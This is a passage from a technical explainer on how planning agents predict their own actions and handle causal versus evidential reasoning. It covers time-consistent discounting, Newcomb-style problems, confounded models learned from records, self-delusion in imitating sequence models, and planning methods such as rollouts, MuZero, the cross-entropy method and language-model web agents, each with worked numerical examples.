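One remedy is to search further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues define agents that maximise over the next k actions and use their self-model only after that. With k = 2, the search includes the choice in the water, so the agent jumps. Kim and Lee instead make Self-AIXI choose at random in a small share of cases. Sooner or later it jumps, which gives its self-model the evidence it lacked, but random choices in the water will sometimes make it sink. Kim and Lee prove that this version comes within a small margin of the best possible return in the long run. Their proof doesn't need the disputed assumption, but it still requires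 ζ to include the agent's own policy.

Wyeth also tried to prove a more transparent result, that an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing by the same rule does nearly as well as possible. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

An agent can also be right to distrust its later self. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A self-predicting agent could learn that it tends to misbehave in those rooms, and so stay out of them.

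### When plans change

An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to carry out its plan when the situation it planned for arrives. Everitt and colleagues regard time inconsistency as a planning error, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

A planning horizon that moves with the agent can cause this error. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth t if the agent drinks it in year t, and the agent always considers only the current year and the next. In year 1 it could drink for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 2, so it plans to drink in year 2. In year 2 it considers year 3, when the wine will be worth 3, and waits again. This repeats every year, so it never drinks the wine. Each year the agent assumed it would drink the next year, because its simulation ended there. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten years would plan from the start to drink in year 10, and would do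 so.

Discounting can have the same effect. Suppose a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. On day 0, a reward of 15 on day 11 (worth 1.25) looks better than a reward of 10 on day 10 (worth 0.91). On day 10, the larger reward is worth 7.5 and the smaller one is worth 10, so the agent takes the smaller one. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, the larger reward is worth 1.35 times as much as the smaller one on any day up to day 10. Discounting doesn't cause this kind of reversal when the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as time passes.

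*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) characterises the consistent discounting schemes. It also shows that an agent which knows its scheme is inconsistent still has a rational policy, one that takes its later choices as given. The wine drinker could adopt the policy of drinking in any even-numbered year. In an even year it expects to wait the next year, so waiting now would bring no reward within its two-year view, and it drinks. In an odd year it does better to wait. It therefore drinks in year 2, which is early but better than never drinking the wine.

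Inconsistency also arises in learning systems that imitate human-like discounting by averaging several constant discount factors. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that if the weights in this average stay fixed, the agent in effect treats every step as the first, and its later choices conflict with its earlier plans. Letting the weights change with time fixes this. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal weights at the start, the weights after one step should be about 0.36 and 0.64, because one step of discounting shrinks the 0.5 term more than the 0.9 term.

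### Three rules for a series of choices

Everitt and colleagues give the agent a fixed lifetime, which removes the problem with discounting, and ask how causal and evidential decision theory extend to several steps. They require the agent's policy to choose, at every history, the action with the highest value by the agent's own rule. The value of an action has the same form throughout:

V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | …) · [ r(e) + V(hae) ]

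where V(hae) is the value of following the policy from history hae onwards. The rules differ in what stands after the bar:

| Rule | Probability of the next percept | Weights of the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the next action | P(e \| h, a) | P(s \| h, a) |
| Conditioning on the policy | P(e \| h, π) | P(s \| h, π) |
| Setting the action | P(e \| h, do(a)) | P(s \| h) |

Here π stands for the event that the agent follows its policy from the present action to the end of its life. Conditioning on the next action gives what the agent should believe given what it does now, while conditioning on the policy also takes its later actions into account. An action planned for next week can therefore change what the agent expects to see today.

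One might expect a fourth rule, which sets the whole policy at once. Everitt and colleagues prove that it would predict the same next percept as setting the action alone. With two steps left, setting the policy gives the first percept the probability

P(e₁ | h, do(π)) = Σ_s P(s | h) · P(e₁ | s, h, a₁) · Σ_e₂ P(e₂ | s, h, a₁e₁a₂)

The last sum adds the probabilities of every percept that could follow the second action. These add up to 1 whatever a₂ is, so the sum drops out and leaves the formula for setting a₁. With more steps, one sums out the percepts in the same way, starting with the last.

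The argument fails for conditioning, because the product then also contains the probabilities of the actions:

P(e₁ | h, π) ∝ Σ_s P(s | h) · P(a₁ | s, h) · P(e₁ | s, h, a₁) · P(a₂ | s, h, a₁e₁)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor is the probability that the agent would follow its policy after e₁. It varies with the hidden state and with e₁, so it doesn't cancel out. It gives more weight to states and percepts after which the planned action is likely.

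### What a simulated action leaves behind

The theorem covers only the next percept. Setting an action creates a difficulty for later percepts, because Everitt and colleagues' rule adds the set action to the simulated history at the following step and treats actions in the history as evidence.

Suppose the agent in the original kitten example feels the pleasure of petting at once but the illness one step later. When the simulation reaches the second step, the parasite has a probability of 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after not petting, so petting is worth 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7 and not petting is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Conditioning on the action gave the same values, even though here the agent set it. If the agent instead sets its whole policy and adds up the expected rewards, the parasite's probability stays at 0.5, so petting is worth −4 and not petting is worth −5. Expectimax with environment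 models works in this second way, because only percepts change its weights.

However, an agent that plans this way may mispredict its later actions. Suppose that at the second step it can buy a medicine that costs 7 and prevents the illness. At the start the expected harm is 5, so it plans to pet the kitten and skip the medicine. If it treats its past actions as evidence, then after petting the kitten it puts the expected harm at 8 and buys the medicine. By its original beliefs, petting the kitten and then buying the medicine is worth 1 − 7 = −6, less than the −5 for leaving the kitten alone. To plan well, the agent has to predict its later choices using the beliefs it will have when it makes them, while judging the outcomes by the beliefs it has now.

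### The kitten and the doctor

The two ways of conditioning give different results in Everitt and colleagues' sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It can first see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. The agent is equally likely to go to the doctor with or without the parasite, so going is not evidence about whether it has the parasite.

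An agent that doesn't go always meets a kitten if it is healthy. If it is infected, it falls ill straight away with probability 0.8, which subtracts 10 from its reward, and otherwise meets a kitten. As before, infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, and petting adds 1. An infected agent that meets the kitten still falls ill afterwards.

Both conditioning agents would leave the kitten alone, so they choose between seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, and neither seeing the doctor nor petting the kitten.

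An agent that conditions on its next action reasons as follows. Skipping the doctor says nothing about the parasite, so it will fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With probability 0.6 it will meet a kitten. If it then leaves the kitten alone, the parasite has a probability of only 1/21, because infected agents seldom get that far and seldom refrain. The value of skipping the doctor is

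0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

so it goes to the doctor.

An agent that conditions on its policy includes its future restraint in the evidence from the start. It supposes that it is the sort of agent that would leave a kitten alone. Such agents are mostly healthy, so it concludes that it is probably healthy too and doesn't need the doctor. In the calculation, the probability of falling ill at once drops from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32. (The paper prints 20/31 at one point, but uses the correct figure afterwards.) Skipping the doctor is then worth

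10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5

and the agent stays at home. Its intention about the kitten has done nothing to the parasite.

An agent that sets its actions would pet the kitten if it met one. If it skips the doctor, it expects −5 from the parasite and 0.6 from the chance to pet the kitten, for a total of −4.4. Seeing the doctor has a higher expected value, so the agent does that.

The figure of −3.5 depends on how the model treats an agent that falls ill at once. This agent never meets a kitten, but the model still gives it a second action, which has no effect. The policy's choice for that action has a probability of 1/2, so conditioning on the policy discards half of the cases in which the agent falls ill at once. Without that second action, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the agent would go to the doctor.

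This doesn't undermine the story, because the formula counts only actions that the agent actually takes. An infected agent that never meets a kitten can't reveal that it would have petted one. If the agent could condition on what it *would* do on meeting a kitten, the parasite would have a probability of 0.2 from the outset. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −2, and the agent would reassure itself even more than it does in the paper.

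Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that conditions on a policy usually could not make rain less likely by resolving to do something very improbable whenever it rains. If it did rain, the improbable action would rarely be the best one, so a time-consistent policy would not include it. Such a policy can include the resolution to leave the kitten alone, because an agent that conditions does prefer to leave it alone when the time comes.

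Researchers disagree on which form of conditioning is natural. Wyeth and Hutter call conditioning on the next action alone somewhat short-sighted, since the agent plans ahead but doesn't treat its intended later decisions as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues adopt it because they find conditioning on a policy hard to formalise in their setting and unlike how current prediction models work.

### Looking into the box

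In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent facing Newcomb's boxes may first look into the opaque one, free of charge. The predictor is again wrong 1% of the time, and both contents are equally likely at the start. The values in dollars are:

| Policy | Conditioning on the next action | Conditioning on the policy | Setting the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
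| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

An agent that sets its actions takes both boxes either way, so it is indifferent to looking inside first. An agent that conditions on its next action refuses to look, because once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them and it will take both boxes. Looking therefore leads to a policy worth $501,000 and not looking to one worth $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

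For an agent that conditions on its policy, looking and then taking one box is also worth $990,000. But this policy isn't time-consistent, because the agent would take both boxes after looking, whatever it saw. Since it can't rely on itself to carry out the plan, it doesn't look either.

### Paying to be bound

The agent that sets its actions also has a costly problem in a further variation, where it can pay $300,000 to sign a contract before the predictor makes its prediction. The contract obliges it to pay $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The predictor takes the contract into account and fills the opaque box if the agent signs.

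| Policy | Conditioning (either way) | Setting the action |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't sign, take both | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Agents that condition refuse the contract because they expect to take one box without it. The agent that sets its actions signs the contract because it knows that it would otherwise take both boxes for the extra $1,000. The $2,000 penalty outweighs that gain. Because the agent signs before the prediction, signing also causes the predictor to fill the box, an effect that causal decision theory counts. After the prediction, the contract would be useless to this agent.

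The agent is thus sensible to pay $300,000, given its correct forecast of its own behaviour. It expects $501,000 without the contract only because it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the box being full. If it is certain that it will take both boxes and knows how accurate the predictor is, it should expect only $11,000 without the contract, and it would pay up to $989,000 to sign.

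## Models learned from recorded behaviour

The examples so far gave the agent an environment model, but in practice it usually has to learn one from records of what followed each action when someone chose it. A planner can then correctly set each action as a hypothesis and still get the same answer as conditioning on the action, because the model has learned the conditional probabilities from those records.

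*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. Even from accurate hospital records, a model could learn that leaving hospital makes patients more likely to be healthy, because doctors discharge patients who have recovered. A planner that relied on this model might send everyone home. The doctors' findings affect both the discharge and the patient's later health, so they are a confounder if the model doesn't include them.

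### The bear in the forest

In an example from Rezende and colleagues, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met and then either hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy bear earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0.

Suppose the agent learns a model that takes a sequence of actions, such as "visit, hug", and predicts the final reward without predicting the bear. This is a partial model, one that leaves out some of what the agent observes. Such models are popular because predicting every future camera image takes a lot of computation, and most of the detail in an image is irrelevant to the choice. MuZero plans with a partial model.

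If the agent visits the forest and hugs whatever it meets, it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. But suppose the records come from an agent that mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. Almost every recorded hug then has a reward of 1, so the model predicts a reward close to 1 for "visit, hug". The planner compares this with the 0.6 for staying at home and goes to the forest. Even the best policy there, hugging teddy bears and running from grizzlies, earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent should have stayed at home.

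Let b stand for the bear, a for the second action and π for the behaviour policy. From the records, the model learns

E[r | visit, a] = Σ_b P(b | visit, a) · E[r | b, a]

where P(b | visit, a) = P(b) · π(a | b) / Σ_b′ P(b′) · π(a | b′)

The planner needs

E[r | do(visit), do(a)] = Σ_b P(b) · E[r | b, a]

These are the two formulas from the kitten example, with the bear as the hidden state. The behaviour policy appears only in the learned version, so the model's prediction depends on who produced the records, although the forest is always the same:

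| Who produced the records | Predicted reward for "visit, hug" |
|---|---|
| An agent that hugs 90% of teddy bears and 10% of grizzlies | 0.85 |
| An agent that hugs half of each | 0.25 |
| An agent that hugs 10% of teddy bears and 90% of grizzlies | −0.35 |

The planner leaves home whenever more than about 73% of the recorded hugs went to teddy bears. More records of the same behaviour would only make the model's wrong estimate more precise. The problem gets worse as the agent's behaviour improves, because an agent that learns to avoid grizzlies keeps bad hugs out of its records.

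One solution is to collect records from an agent that chooses without looking at the bear. Its actions are then independent of the hidden state, so the two formulas agree. But Rezende and colleagues point out that in a complex environment, an agent that ignores what it sees would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting situations.

### Recording the intention

A model that predicted every percept in full, including the bear, would also give the right answer, because it would contain everything the behaviour policy had used. Rezende and colleagues propose something cheaper. An agent turns what it sees into an action in several stages, and its designers can record a variable z from one of those stages. If the bear can influence the action only through z, then

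E[r | do(visit), do(a)] = Σ_z P(z | visit) · E[r | visit, z, a]

and the model can learn both factors on the right from the records.

A convenient choice for z is the action the agent intended. Learning agents often replace a small share of their intended actions with random ones to explore. These random actions are essential here because without them the records would contain no examples of what happens when the agent intends to run but hugs instead.

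Suppose the careful agent intends to hug every teddy bear and run from every grizzly. Its records then give these average rewards:

| Intention | Probability | Reward if it hugs | Reward if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Run | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Setting the second action to "hug" gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is correct.

However, 0.25 still understates what the agent could earn in the forest. "Visit, hug" is worth 0.25 and "visit, run" is worth 0. As in the example with actions x and y, an agent can do better if its second action depends on the percept, and here it earns 0.5. Staying at home is still the better choice when the reward there is 0.6, but if that reward were only 0.4, a planner that compared fixed sequences would wrongly stay at home.

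The repaired model can also evaluate policies, because the planner can choose a different action for each simulated intention. In the table, the best plan is to hug after an intention to hug and run after an intention to run. Its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The best plan the model can find depends on how much information the intentions give about the bear. If the behaviour policy picked its intentions at random, they would give no information, and the best plan would be to hug every bear, which earns 0.25. If the agent always intended to hug grizzlies and run from teddy bears, the best plan would be to do the opposite of what it intended, which again earns 0.5. The gamblers in the casino could improve their results in the same way. The model can't evaluate a plan that depends on anything other than the starting situation, the actions and z, so the agent may have to collect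 new records and retrain it.

### How much the repair helped

Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random behaviour policies for the forest and calculated what each kind of model would learn from them. The best plan in the repaired model was always worth at least as much as the behaviour policy, and the agent could achieve the plan's predicted value in the real environment. The ordinary partial model's predictions became unrealistically optimistic as the behaviour policy improved.

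They then added the option of staying at home and trained policies entirely inside the learned models. The records came from an agent that visited the forest half of the time and chose the right action there with probability 0.9. The ordinary model predicted a reward above 0.6 for its new policy, but the policy received less. The policy trained in the repaired model achieved the optimal reward of 0.6, as that model predicted.

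The problem also appeared in larger environments. MiniPacman is a small version of the arcade game in which the ghosts move unpredictably. Planners using the ordinary model collected visibly less reward there than planners using the repaired one, although all the models learned from the same policy's behaviour. In a three-dimensional maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right. The repaired model's simulations ended with food about half the time, which was the correct rate, while the ordinary model's ended with food too often.

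A search like MuZero's did surprisingly well even with the ordinary model. The model's estimate for the first action is correct because the model takes the agent's situation at that point as an input. The bear affects only the choice of later actions. A shallow search relies mostly on the first estimate. A deeper search gives more weight to the later, biased estimates, so looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions. In the forest problem, expectimax went wrong with the ordinary model once the search reached a depth of three.

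### When a model imitates someone who knew more

The bear model takes actions as inputs and predicts rewards, whereas a sequence model predicts the next item in a record, whether action or percept. Language models are the best-known sequence models. One can turn a sequence model into an agent by training it on records of experts' behaviour and then letting it carry out the actions it predicts.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail when the experts knew something that the records leave out. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model learns from records of many such rounds, but the records don't include what the expert was told.

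When the model has to act, it gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random, say box 1. In the records, everyone who opened box 1 found a prize there, so the model then predicts a prize with probability 1. It would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is 0.5, because the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own guess as evidence, as if an expert had made it. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the model has observed an event it gave probability zero, and Bayes' rule no longer defines an updated probability.

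The same mistake affects agents that choose by conditioning on success. Some systems learn from records labelled with the total reward, and users try to get good behaviour by asking for the actions that go with a high total. In the bear example, suppose a user asks for a reward of 1. Staying at home always pays 0.6, so every record with a reward of 1 begins with a visit to the forest. Asking for a reward of 1 amounts to assuming that the bear will be a teddy bear, so the system goes to the forest, even though no policy can average more than 0.5 there.

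### The corrected update

To avoid self-delusion, an imitator has to treat its own past actions as set. With s for the hidden state, such as the location of the prize, the two ways of updating after an action and a percept are

P(s | a, e) ∝ P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

P(s | do(a), e) ∝ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The factor P(a | s) is the probability that the expert would have taken this action in state s. The imitator includes this factor in the calculation when the expert acted, but has to leave it out when the imitator itself acted.

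Over many steps, with a hidden state that stays the same, the imitator proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a weight w(s) for each hidden state, equal to the state's prior probability.
2. It calculates the probability of each action as Σ_s w(s) · P(a | s, h), which averages over what the expert would do in each state.
3. It draws an action from these probabilities and carries it out, leaving the weights as they are.
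4. It observes the percept and multiplies each weight by P(e | s, h, a), the probability of that percept in state s.
5. It divides the weights by their total and returns to step 2.

In the box example, opening box 1 leaves both weights at 0.5. If the imitator then finds the frog, the weight of "the prize is in box 1" falls to 0 and the weight of "the prize is in box 2" rises to 1.

The weights of environment models changed in the same way in expectimax, where only percepts counted as evidence. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, had already derived the rule for agents that are uncertain about their own best policy. They explain that an agent can be surprised by what it observes, but not by actions it chose.

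Steps 2 and 3 have the same effect as drawing one hidden state at random, according to the weights, and acting as the expert would in that state. This is a general form of Thompson sampling. It requires knowing what the expert would do in every hidden state. Because it doesn't look ahead to what an action might reveal, it needs less computation than expectimax but can collect less reward.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit problem. One of five arms pays out with probability 0.75, and the others pay out with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on the pull, the products are 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 for arm 3 and 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 for each other arm. If it sets the pull,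 they are 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Dividing by the totals gives

| | Probability that arm 3 is best | Probability for each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the pull, conditioning | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| After the pull, setting | 0.08 | 0.23 |

After arm 3 is pulled and fails, the imitator that conditions on its own actions assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being the best. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, and a pull is a third as likely to fail if the arm is the best one. Conditioning on both the pull and the failure therefore doubles the odds that the arm is the best.

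The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three imitators that conditioned on their actions settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times. All three imitators that set their actions tried several arms and then settled on the best one. The runs are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because even an imitator that was sure of arm 3 should pull it only 60% of the time, so 19 pulls out of 20 would be very rare under the stated probabilities.

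### Words as actions

A language model's actions are the words it produces, and its percepts are the words a user types. People who write about a restaurant's menu have usually seen it. If a model outputs a guess that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers and then treats that sentence as written by someone who has seen the menu, it will continue as if the menu listed cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues also warn that if generated text enters the training data, a model that learns from it will have its own biases confirmed.

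The error is small when the user's words make the hidden facts plain, because the model's own words then add little and the two updates are nearly the same. It is largest when the user's words are ambiguous and the model can't collect more information.

If an expert is available during training, a model can learn the corrected update from examples, using a method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. Suppose the prize is in box 2, but the model isn't given this information. It predicts what the expert would do, draws its own action from that prediction and opens box 1. The expert then reveals that they would have opened box 2, and training raises the probability that the model gives to box 2. The history, however, continues with the model's own action and the frog it found. Over many rounds, the model's choices are unrelated to where the prize is, so it learns not to treat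 them as evidence of the prize's location.

Recordings alone don't allow this. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because in that round the prize was in box 1. Even a dataset that contained every possible sequence would have this problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning an adaptive policy from such recordings an open problem, and thought any solution would need assumptions about what the experts knew.

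### When a joint model supports planning

Some robot controllers first predict a future image or video and then infer an action that fits it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) calls these world-action models. Yu proves that, with ideal training on the same records, they choose each action exactly as often as a system that simply copies its demonstrators, so predicting the future does not lead them to choose better actions.

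As an illustration, suppose a human operator has shown a robot how to pick up cups. The operator used the rim 80% of the time and the handle 20% of the time, for no reason that affected the result. Gripping the rim works half of the time, and gripping the handle works 90% of the time. A model of actions and outcomes together would learn these probabilities:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0.40 | 0.40 |
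| Handle | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A controller that draws an outcome from this model and then draws an action that fits it will grip the rim 80% of the time, just as the operator did. If its designers fix the outcome to success, it will still grip the rim in 0.40 / 0.58, or 69%, of cases, because most recorded successes involved the rim. A planner that sets each action in turn uses the table row for that action. It calculates success rates of 0.40 / 0.80 = 50% for the rim and 0.18 / 0.20 = 90% for the handle, so it always grips the handle. The controller succeeds 58% of the time when it draws the outcome from the model and 62% when the outcome is fixed to success, while the planner succeeds 90% of the time.

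The same joint model can thus support either imitation or planning. In general, a planner can recover the probability of outcome y after action a from the two parts of a world-action model:

P(y | h, a) = P(y | h) · P(a | h, y) / P(a | h)

For this to equal P(y | h, do(a)), Yu requires three conditions in addition to an accurate model:

- **Consistency.** The outcome recorded after an action is the one that setting the same action would have produced.
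- **Exchangeability.** Given the recorded history, the choice of action was independent of what each action would have led to.
- **Positivity.** In the situation in question, the demonstrator took every action that the planner compares at least some of the time.

The controller must then actually set the candidate actions and compare their outcomes, as the planner did with the cups.

Yu gives a counterexample for exchangeability. A demonstrator sees a coin toss that the records leave out, and takes action 1 after heads and action 0 after tails. In one world, the outcome always equals the action. In another, the outcome is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, whatever the action. The two worlds produce identical records, since the recorded outcome matches the action in both. But setting action 1 produces outcome 1 every time in the first world and only half of the time in the second. The robot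 therefore could not tell from a perfect model of the records which world it is in.

In another of Yu's examples, positivity fails because the demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in another, and the records don't show which world the learner is in. An imitator always takes action 0, so it may miss out on 0.5. With only these records, any learner does best by taking action 1 half of the time, which limits its expected loss to 0.25 in either world. If the learner can try action 1 once, it finds out which world it is in and can choose correctly from then on.

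Hidden facts about the world don't necessarily violate exchangeability. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) make this point in *WhatIf* about a robot that pushes blocks of unknown mass and friction. If the robot's controller chose each push using only the recorded history, the model can safely learn from the results, by the same argument as for the can-collecting robot. Exchangeability can fail if the controller also used information missing from the records, such as how heavy a block felt. The paper's remedies include recording the missing information and choosing some actions at random.

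### One saved state, two actions

A simulator is a more direct way to learn what actions do, because it can run the same situation more than once. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the simulator's complete state, including its random-number generator. They then run it forward twice from that state, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is the same in both runs, so any difference between the two futures is due to the action.

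Their models predict a compact numerical summary of the next image instead of the image itself. Training normally rewards such a model for predicting each future accurately. Resani and Shi also train theirs to predict the difference between the two futures. To isolate the benefit of this second objective, they compare each model with a control that trains on the same pairs of runs but treats the two runs in each pair as separate examples.

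The main test used Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block. Resani and Shi further trained an existing model on 10,000 pairs of runs, in half of which the action moved the block. Averaged over three training runs, the new objective reduced the error in the predicted differences from 0.213 to 0.153 (28.4%). The model's ordinary predictions also improved.

The gain was smaller on more typical data. In 5,000 new pairs not selected by outcome, only 6.5% of the actions moved the block, and the error fell by 11.2%. When Resani and Shi converted the predictions for those 6.5% into movements of the block, the new model was about 3% worse than the control. On the same measure, a model trained on natural sequences of expert actions had an error 13.5% lower than its control's when tested on similar sequences.

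In a second environment, a robot finger pushed a block whose mass and friction changed in the tests. Models trained from scratch with the new objective predicted the effects of actions about 20% more accurately than the control, but their error in predicting what would actually happen next was about 50% higher. Adding the objective only after ordinary training avoided this increase and still reduced the error in predicted effects by about 13%.

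These comparisons show that a model can learn more from the same interventions when its training compares them directly. They don't measure the harm done by confounded records, because the control also learned from both runs of each pair. It is less clear that training this way leads to better decisions. When Resani and Shi added the method to an existing planner, the planner's success rate changed by no more than three percentage points.

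Yang and colleagues give a reason to pair runs during planning as well. If a planner tests two actions in the same simulated situations, luck affects both similarly and partly cancels out of the comparison. When the two actions' returns have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the planner needs a tenth as many simulated runs to rank them as reliably as it would with unpaired runs.

Both uses require restoring a situation exactly. A real robot can push a block and put it back, but the second attempt will start from a slightly different position and meet different disturbances. Resani and Shi warn that differences between real trials would therefore be noisy and perhaps biased.

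## How built systems simulate and average, and where they err

Because exact expectimax has too many futures to add up, working systems sample some of them, search only the promising ones, or both.

### Sampled rollouts

A rollout is one simulated future. An agent can evaluate its actions with rollouts as follows:

1. It draws one of its environment models at random, with probabilities equal to their weights.
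2. It feeds the chosen action into that model and draws a percept. This step sets the action, because the draw in step 1 did not depend on it.
3. It continues to the horizon, choosing later actions by a rule that looks only at the simulated history, and adds up the rewards.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 many times and averages the totals. This step takes the average.
5. It does the same for every other action and takes the one with the highest average.

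The rule in step 3 must be the same whichever model the agent draws. Otherwise, the estimates will be too high, as they were when the agent planned separately in each model.

The number of rollouts needed depends on how much the totals vary and how close the actions are in value. In the one-step example with models A and B, x is worth 0.4 and y is worth 0.5. A single rollout of x gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, so an agent that tries each action once picks x 40% of the time. The probability of this mistake falls to about 15% with 25 rollouts of x and about 2% with 100, because quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the typical error of the average.

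### Tree search and MuZero

A fixed rule for later actions may be a poor one. Tree search improves on it by using the results of earlier simulations to decide which actions to try in later ones. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which combines tree search with a learned model. It set new records on Atari video games and played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. It chooses an action in these steps:

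1. It converts its observation into a list of numbers that summarises the situation. (The paper calls this list a hidden state, but it is an internal summary and not a hidden fact about the world.)
2. It follows a path of actions from there. It favours actions that have done well in the search so far, and actions that a trained network recommends but the search has seldom tried.
3. When the path reaches an untried action, it feeds that action into the learned model, which returns the next summary and a predicted reward. This step sets the action.
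4. It estimates the return from the new summary onwards with another learned function. This estimate, the value, replaces all the later steps.
5. It adds the value to the rewards along the path and updates the running average of each action on the path. This step takes the average.
6. After a fixed number of paths, it takes the action that it explored most.

The search revisits good actions more often than bad ones, so its averages gradually approach the result of choosing the best action at each step. But the model produces only one next summary for each action, so any averaging over chance events must happen inside the learned predictions.

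In the two-step example, the best second step after x is worth 1 if the first reward was 1, and 0.5 if it was 0. An agent that has learned these values needs to simulate only one step to find that x is worth 1.1. If it has wrongly learned an estimate of 0.7 instead of 1, it values x at 0.4 × (1 + 0.7) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 0.98 and chooses y, which is worth 1.0.

### The cross-entropy method

A robot's action may be a list of continuous quantities, such as how far to move in each direction, so a planner can't try every action. Many planners for robots use the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows a random search. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) chose it for PlaNet, an agent that learns from camera images, because it was robust and solved every task when given the true dynamics. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, use it with these settings:

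1. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions from a probability distribution.
2. It feeds each sequence into the model and predicts where it would lead. This step sets the actions.
3. It scores each sequence by how close the predicted end is to the goal. If the model is random, the planner should average several rollouts here. The model in *AD-WM* is deterministic, so it runs each sequence once.
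4. It keeps the 30 best sequences, called the elites, and fits a new distribution to them.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 until it has done 30 rounds, then carries out the start of the resulting plan and searches again from the new observation.

The planner thus examines 9,000 sequences per decision. Its distribution over actions only directs the search, though it may look like a self-model. Making an action more likely in step 4 doesn't change any belief about the world.

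Because the method compares fixed sequences, it would take y twice in the two-step example, even if it planned again after the first step.

### Language models that simulate before acting

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a language model to predict in words the result of each action. In the paper's example, the agent considers three actions, simulates two steps after each, and takes the first action of the best-scoring sequence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models specifically to predict the next observation from the history and the current action, in environments that include web browsers, computer terminals and phones.

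*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that separates these tasks. One prompt summarises the current page. Another proposes 20 actions, and the program merges the duplicates. A third predicts the page summary that would follow each remaining action. A critic then judges each predicted result 20 times on how well it serves the goal, and the agent takes the action with the best score. The repeated judgments average out the critic's inconsistency, but they don't account for the different pages a click might lead to.

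Deng and colleagues compared this agent with a version that took the first action proposed:

| Task | First proposal | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flights that meet several requirements | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| Questions that need several websites | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| General web tasks | 19% | 23% |

On the flight task, simulation also reduced the share of runs that ended in repeated actions from 44.4% to 18.9%. The gain on general web tasks was only four tasks out of 100. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the simulating agent also had 20 proposals and a critic. The experiments used GPT-4o in late 2024, so they are weak evidence of how much simulation would add to a current model.

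In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent imagines a single future, several steps long, in which it follows its own policy. It then reflects on any problems in that future and chooses its real action. It doesn't simulate each alternative, so it can notice that its present course will fail but not know which other action would succeed.

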